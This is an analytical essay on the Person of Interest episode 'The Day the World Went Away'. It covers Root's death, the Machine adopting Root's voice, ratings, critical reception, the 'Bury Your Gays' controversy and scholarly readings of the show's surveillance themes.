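Finch spends what he expects to be his last minutes on a rooftop with a bullet wound in his side, while the Machine confuses the present with its memories. Root appears beside him in bodily form and talks to him. TV Tropes notes that the surveillance footage shows nobody there, so Finch is imagining her. But she also stands beside Reese as he dies, and appears at the funeral of Reese's father in the 1970s, where neither Finch nor the grown Root could have been. In those scenes, Acker's body represents the Machine on screen.

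On the roof, the Machine remembers that everyone dies alone, but it can't remember what came next. Finch finds it funny that the Machine worked out the meaning of life and then forgot it. It remembers the rest just in time. Two policemen had dealt with a businessman who dropped dead in the street. After one of them broke the news to the family, he told his partner that if even one person remembers you, "then maybe you never really die at all".

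The policeman's claim is similar to what Root said in the car, but much weaker. Root's theory required the Machine, its cameras and a model good enough to pass for the original, while his requires only one person who remembers, and he says "maybe". AfterEllen's critic gives the example of her grandmothers, whom she never met but remembers from what her parents told her. No one would call that a simulation. The Machine could have repeated Root's theory, but it passes on the policeman's instead.

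The fifth season opened with Root's voice saying "If you can hear this, you're alone" over an empty, wrecked subway station. The finale reveals that the speaker is the Machine, recording a tape for the copy of itself that Reese is about to send to a satellite to destroy Samaritan's last copy. When TV Insider asked after the 100th episode whether the speaker was Root or the Machine, Nolan wouldn't answer. So the audience had been unable to tell them apart for most of a season. That is decent evidence for "virtually indistinguishable", although the voices would be hard to tell apart anyway because one actress plays both parts.

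### "Uploaded"

The makers recall planning the voice long in advance. At Comic-Con, about three years before the 100th episode, a fan asked when the Machine would get one. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Secrets*, Nolan recalls the reply as, "Someday, but you won't like how it happens." He told TV Insider that they already knew where Root was heading and had begun to write her third-season scenes in the psychiatric hospital. Those episodes fit the plan, but the other evidence for it is what Nolan and Plageman said in 2016, after it had worked.

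In the summer of 2015, just before Comic-Con, the producers told Acker that Root was going to die. She told IGN that they added, "You're becoming a god." They then had her record the voiceover for a trailer, so she was playing the Machine as Root months before she filmed Root's death.

After Amy Acker had said her goodbyes on set, the producers asked her back to speak the Machine's lines in person. She told TVLine that she lay out of sight on the back seat while Emerson drove in the car scenes for "Synecdoche". She found this difficult because Root and Finch had communicated so much through looks and body language. Those may be part of what the Workprint's reviewer missed.

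Acker also wondered about the part of Root that the Machine doesn't get right. In TV Insider, she asked "What is that leftover" that has the Machine saying words Root might or might not believe. She called the change from Root speaking for the Machine to the Machine speaking as Root "seamless, but at the same time, complicated", which fits the three episodes well.

Nolan is less cautious. In one answer to TV Insider, he first says the Machine is adopting some of Root's "mannerisms, voice, personality", which is what viewers see, and then says Root gets "uploaded into the Machine and becomes the Machine". Nobody uploads her on screen. The Machine had been modelling her for years, and her death gave it a reason to use that model but didn't change the model itself. "Uploaded" describes well what Root had always wanted, and Nolan seems to mean it partly that way, since he calls this the new beginning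 she would have chosen.

Nolan went further after the finale. In TV Insider's *The 'Person of Interest' Bosses on the Series Finale's Farewells* (2016), the interviewer asked whether the restored Machine still has Root's voice. "The Machine is still Root," Nolan answered, comparing it to an amnesiac who wakes up and finds notes about who they used to be. That comparison fits poorly with a 99.6% accurate model of Root. The copy that returns from the satellite has the Machine's core code but not its experiences, according to TV Tropes, and the model depended on years of watching her. The tape might teach the copy her voice, but nothing on screen shows that it still has the rest of the model.

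Shortly afterwards a payphone rings in the street, and Shaw answers it. Nolan told TVLine that Shaw is hearing Root's voice and that their relationship goes on "in this new form". The writers had given the two a few lines, but cut them because the dialogue got in the way of the music, so viewers only see Shaw listen, hang up and smile at a camera. Nolan regretted that the moment wasn't clearer.

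## How viewers, critics and scholars judged the episode

### Ratings and reviews

Nielsen estimated that 6.66 million people in the United States watched "The Day the World Went Away" the night it aired, including about 1% of adults aged 18 to 49. That was 21% more than the 5.49 million who had watched "Sotto Voce" the evening before. People who recorded the episode and watched it within a week brought the total to 8.96 million. No other CBS programme did better that night.

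The 21% gain over "Sotto Voce" is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the 100th episode, because "Sotto Voce" aired on Memorial Day, the same night as a Stanley Cup final game. CBS was also airing two or three episodes of the last season a week, which makes any single night's ratings hard to interpret. Most of the 6.66 million viewers chose to watch before they knew who would die, and Nielsen counted those who loved the episode the same way as those who swore off the show afterwards.

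Critics mostly loved the episode. Matt Fowler of IGN gave it 10 out of 10, partly for removing major characters while pushing Finch towards something dark. Alexa Planje gave it an A in The A.V. Club's *Some die so that others may truly live on Person of Interest* and admired its balance of philosophical talk and complicated action. Planje thought it was about legacy: people who risk their lives for others will die, but they can live on in the Machine's database, much as the series would live on at Netflix.

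VG Culture HQ called it the best episode so far and, more surprisingly, a love story between Finch and Root. Their last conversation is the heart of the episode. But Root was also in love with Shaw, who had come back to her one episode earlier, and some viewers found it very hard to forgive Root's death so soon afterward.

### Another death in 2016

In its headline about the episode, *Entertainment Weekly* called Root's death "TV's latest lesbian fatality". Doux Reviews' critic heard about the death before watching and was ready to attack the show for killing a fan favourite just to shock people. That anger came from the previous few months of television rather than the episode itself.

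Critics use the term "Bury Your Gays" for the habit of killing gay characters in fiction, often soon after they find love and often to develop someone else's story. In *Toxic regulation*, Cameron (2018) lists 25 female characters, including Root, who had shown interest in other women and who died on American television in 2016, across 21 shows. Some of them died after Root, but the pattern was already notorious by the end of May. Cameron also cites a count by the website Autostraddle, which found that 31% of the lesbian and bisexual female characters on finished shows since 1970 were dead and that 10% had a happy ending.

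Cameron gives no comparable figures for straight characters, who also die in large numbers on shows with a lot of gun violence, so we can't tell from the 31% how much worse queer women fare. But it is hard to believe that only one in ten straight women on finished shows ended up happy.

The protests began after the death of Lexa, a character on the post-apocalyptic drama *The 100*. In the episode of 3 March 2016, a stray bullet killed her just after she and the heroine, Clarke, had slept together for the first time. The show's writers had courted queer viewers on Twitter for more than a year. When a rumour of her death leaked, the showrunner, Jason Rothenberg, posted pictures from the set in which she seemed to be alive. He lost more than ten thousand followers after the episode and apologised three weeks later.

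Fans later raised over $170,000 for the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among young LGBTQ people. Some also wished violence on the people who made the show. Cameron focuses mainly on where this anger came from and lists Root's death without discussing it.

Root's death resembles Lexa's on *The 100*, at least in outline. Each woman is killed by a bullet aimed at someone else, soon after she and the woman she loves finally get together. The argument over whether Root's bullet was "stray" was therefore also about how closely her death resembled Lexa's. AfterEllen's critic insisted that the bullet was not stray, and added that this would be her only reference to *The 100*, which she had never watched.

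But Lexa was a guest character, and *The 100* carried on for years without her, while Root had been in *Person of Interest* since its first season, and the series had only three episodes left. Nolan had also told fans years earlier that they wouldn't like how the Machine got its voice, which was more honest than Rothenberg's photographs.

### What AfterEllen's critic could not accept

The most careful complaint comes from AfterEllen, which covers television for lesbian and bisexual women, although its critic thought the death suited Root. The critic argues that Root was the Machine's prophet, and that prophets often don't live to see the world they help to make. In the critic's view, Root had redeemed herself as far as she ever would, Shaw was back, and only death could bring Root any closer to the Machine.

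The critic still calls Root's death "another Buried Gay". She points out that the main cast had by then lost a black woman, Carter, and a gay woman, while Shaw, whom she describes as a bisexual Iranian woman, had seemed to die twice. She also objects that Root dies, on one level at least, to develop a white male lead. She thinks Reese's death could have served that purpose better, because his story was long over and he had devoted his life to Finch's cause.

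Her objection about Finch needs qualifying. He makes his threat before he knows that Root is dead, so Root's death can't be what changes his mind. But the makers describe the episode as being about him. Plageman told TVLine that they had always wanted to explore the side of Finch that had "finally had enough". Nolan said that Finch watches his long-held plan fail with the deaths of two friends, which clearly describes two characters dying to move a third.

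Killing Reese would not have had the same effect, however. Root was the one who had told Finch that his principles would get them all killed, and her death supports her argument. The Machine had also spoken through Root for three seasons, and it had no comparable reason to take Reese's voice.

The critic draws the line at the timing of Root's death. She says Root and Shaw's story is nearly all longing, with the two together for only about half an episode. She doesn't blame the writers for the shortened season, and she believes CBS more or less insisted on the self-contained cases that used up some of it. But she thinks the writers could still have avoided putting the reunion and the death in consecutive episodes. This seems right, because even in a short season of 13 episodes, the writers chose to bring Shaw home in the ninth.

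### The makers' replies

Nolan and Plageman answered the objection in the same TVLine interview. The interviewer had already suggested in their defence that Root was a rich character who died meaningfully. Nolan said he hadn't seen the other shows. He wanted characters to get their due and not feel disposable, and he didn't want the show to use viewers' attachment against them. "We're not trying to sucker-punch the audience," he said, adding that Root's story had always been heading toward her death.

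Cameron has heard this kind of answer before. When critics connect a death to the pattern, showrunners tend to reply that they were only telling a story in which that character had to die. Rothenberg said so about Lexa. Ilene Chaiken of *Empire* said that lesbians should have wanted one of her characters dead, since the character had preyed on a powerful lesbian for her own ends. These answers may be sincere, but a death that had good reasons behind it still belongs to the pattern, because the pattern is made up of such decisions across 21 shows.

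Nolan's claim that Root's death was planned is more credible than most such claims, because the producers told Acker about it months before Lexa died, so they were not copying anyone. But they could still have changed the plan. Nolan told IGN that when work on the fifth season began, they had asked themselves, "Do we really want to go this way?" Even without the deaths of lesbian characters in 2016, they had decades of earlier ones to consider.

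He has good evidence that they did not treat Root as disposable. "We wanted Root to go out like a champ," he told TVLine, and he said that the episode's early budgets ran about 400 percent over. Plageman joked that they wanted to give their daughters something to aspire to, referring to the sniper rifle and the boot on the steering wheel. But the money went to the chase, and Root dies offscreen. AfterEllen's critic found this hard to accept in a show that usually gives its main characters big death scenes.

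Plageman argued that the show gets around the trope "in many ways". He said that Root and Shaw had a real, consummated relationship and that the team had more losses to come.

The interviewer pressed him on the second point, asking whether Root had died without ever having been with Shaw, since viewers had seen them have sex only in one of Samaritan's simulations. Plageman called that "an extremely literal and sad interpretation". Nolan said that a third-season episode, "Mors Praematura", had hinted otherwise, and that there was only so much they could show on CBS. He may well be right about CBS, but viewers who have to learn from an interview that two characters slept together can fairly complain about how little the series showed.

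This part of the exchange fits Cameron's larger theory fairly well. In 1951 the American broadcasters' trade body adopted a code that allowed "illicit sex" to appear only with signs that "retribution and punishment" would follow. The code lapsed in 1982, but Cameron argues that writers kept its habits and still find it easiest to give queer women small parts and early deaths. She offers no direct evidence that the code influenced any modern writers' room. Root's part was also not small, though the half-hidden romance fits the theory better.

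The point about further losses is true. Elias dies in the same episode and Reese in the finale, and Telltale TV describes a tacit agreement between the show and its audience that everyone would die sooner or later. But Finch survives and returns to Grace. Shaw also survives and appears in the last scene of the series, though she has only the Machine's voice on a payphone to return to.

### Is becoming the Machine a way out?

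Nolan replied that Root's story was always going to end with her "basically becoming The Machine". He called this "an evolutionary step" and said it set her death apart from the other deaths. AfterEllen's critic partly agreed. She titled her recap "God is a Lesbian", and she started calling the Machine "she" because it had chosen to represent itself through Root.

The reply fails if the voice isn't Root, because then Root has died and the Machine, which misses her, has borrowed her voice. The last three episodes mostly suggest this. Even if Nolan is right that she survives in the Machine, that may not answer the objection.

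Cameron counts Kelly and Yorkie from *Black Mirror* among the dead on the list of 25 women, without comment. In their episode, "San Junipero", both women die, but their minds live on in a simulated seaside town, where they are young and together. Many viewers think of it as one of the happiest endings a lesbian couple has had on television.

That seems too strict. She says she values duration, meaning that a queer character stays in the story long enough to build up a history, and death matters because it removes the character. Kelly and Yorkie aren't removed in any way that a viewer would mind. By the same standard, Root partly stays in the story, since Acker is in all three remaining episodes. But "San Junipero" had a happy ending because the couple got each other, whereas Shaw gets a message about what Root thought of her and, later, a phone call that viewers can't hear.

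The upload idea, even if one accepts it, does much more for Root than for her relationship with Shaw. Acker told *Entertainment Weekly* that the Machine was Root's first love and that the show had "never been about sexuality". That is a reasonable description of Root, who would probably have chosen this end, but it is little comfort to viewers who had waited two seasons for her love story with Shaw.

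AfterEllen's critic declines to say whether Root's death is an instance of the trope, because the definition is too loose. The Lexa Pledge, which television writers drew up with fans after the protests, shows the difficulty. Its signatories refuse to kill a queer character "solely" to further a straight character's plot. Root's death furthers Finch's plot a great deal, but it also completes her own, so it probably wouldn't break the pledge. By September 2017, 17 people had signed the pledge.

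### A comforting voice for a surveillance system

*Terror TV and Person of Interest*, a short MediaCommons essay, raises a different objection, to the voice itself. The critic had once found the show's view of surveillance "anything but sanguine" but thought worse of it after the final season. In the critic's view, the season begins well. The opening titles break up with glitches, Greer's voice reminds viewers that they asked for this, and the screen reclassifies the heroes from assets to threats. This makes viewers look at a familiar world from the wrong side of the cameras.

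The critic argues that the episodes then take that fear away, first by making the Machine feminine and then by making its routines sentimental, until it seems more human than the humans. The critic complains ("Ugh!") that it spends the last two episodes "in Root/Amy Acker drag", recalling its moral education and teaching its agents that sacrifice is noble.

The essay bases this on the scholar Rebecca Adelman's argument that counter-terrorism dramas such as *Homeland* and *Zero Dark Thirty* often give the work of security to women who visibly suffer over it. Their tears look like remorse, but the work continues unchanged. Viewers feel bad while watching the killing or spying, but not about the acts themselves, and practices that ought to outrage them become easier to tolerate.

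The essay concentrates on the last two episodes, but the line that best supports it comes from the episode before them, when the Machine asks Finch "what is love if not being seen". The line is lovely to hear in Root's voice at a time of mourning. It also comes from a machine that watches everyone in the country and is describing watching as a form of love. The same line would be chilling if Greer said it on Samaritan's behalf.

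One could object that the voice is not comforting when it first arrives, because the jailbreak follows almost at once. If the series were meant only to reassure people about automated surveillance, the voice would have had a gentler debut.

However, reviews of the jailbreak offer some unexpected support for the MediaCommons critic. Reviewers who disliked it mostly blamed Finch, although the Machine had chosen the method. The voice may be part of the reason, since it is hard to be angry with the Machine when it sounds like Root an hour after her death.

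AfterEllen's critic calls the voice "a gesture of deep love and honor", which explains well why the Machine chose it. This reading does not answer the essay either. The MediaCommons critic could fully agree with it, because the complaint is that the love is so persuasive.

The essay is weaker on the history. Root was calling the Machine "she" by the middle of the third season, so the show did not make it feminine late in its run to calm the audience. The essay opens by quoting Fabrizio Cilento's claim, in MediaCommons' *The Aesthetics of the Procedural in Post-911 Cinema* (2016), that films about the War on Terror show process becoming a value in itself, whatever its goal. It leaves out his next point, that the same films can undermine this way of thinking by plunging viewers into its extreme consequences. The jailbreak is arguably one of those consequences.

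The essay shows how the final season could make viewers more relaxed about surveillance or AI, but neither the essay nor the reviews measured whether the voice did so. Finding out would take a survey of viewers.

### Root as the Machine's interface

Scholars have written more about Root's work for the Machine than about her death. In *Tales from the cyborg society*, Trapero-Llobera (2020) compares the series with two other television shows and a video game about artificial minds. She describes Root as a "human interface" that lets the Machine act as an autonomous intelligence, and as its "female face and physical vessel". She compares the arrangement to a video game, with the Machine as the player and Root as the character on the screen.

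The puppet comparison suits the scenes in which Root shoots people without looking at them, but it fits the rest of her partnership with the Machine less well, since Acker, for one, did not think of Root as a puppet. The 100th episode also reverses the comparison, because the Machine loses the body it had been directing, keeps Root's voice and now talks to Finch directly.

Trapero-Llobera does not discuss that change. She gives the show's dates as 2011 to 2015, which leaves out the season in which it happens. But she borrows a useful distinction among several kinds of digital immortality from the philosopher Eric Steinhart. In mind-uploading, a person's mind moves into a better, computational body. In what he calls archaeological resurrection, someone who has died comes back in a digital environment. She connects the Machine with mind-uploading because it draws on everyone's data. Archaeological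 resurrection seems to fit Root better, since nobody uploads her on screen.

She also calls the Machine Finch's alter ego, because he taught it by sharing his own experiences. This describes the flashbacks well but fits the 100th episode less well, because the Machine finally chooses the voice of Root, who had argued with Finch about the Machine for years.

Parke's conference paper *I AM the Interface* also looks at Root across the series. Its subject is posthumanism, a school of thought that doubts whether there is a firm line between people and their technology. Root is an obvious example because she has an implant, and Parke credits the writers with using her to explore the subject thoughtfully.

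A third work, Grondin and Hogue's *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance* (2023), is more about the state than about Root. It treats the series as "a cautionary tale for the future of the national security state", and the warning includes algorithms that make security decisions. This is close to what the MediaCommons critic believed before the final season. The warning is easy to find in Samaritan, but the Machine is a harder case because by the end it too acts on its own judgement, yet the series has given the audience many reasons to love it.
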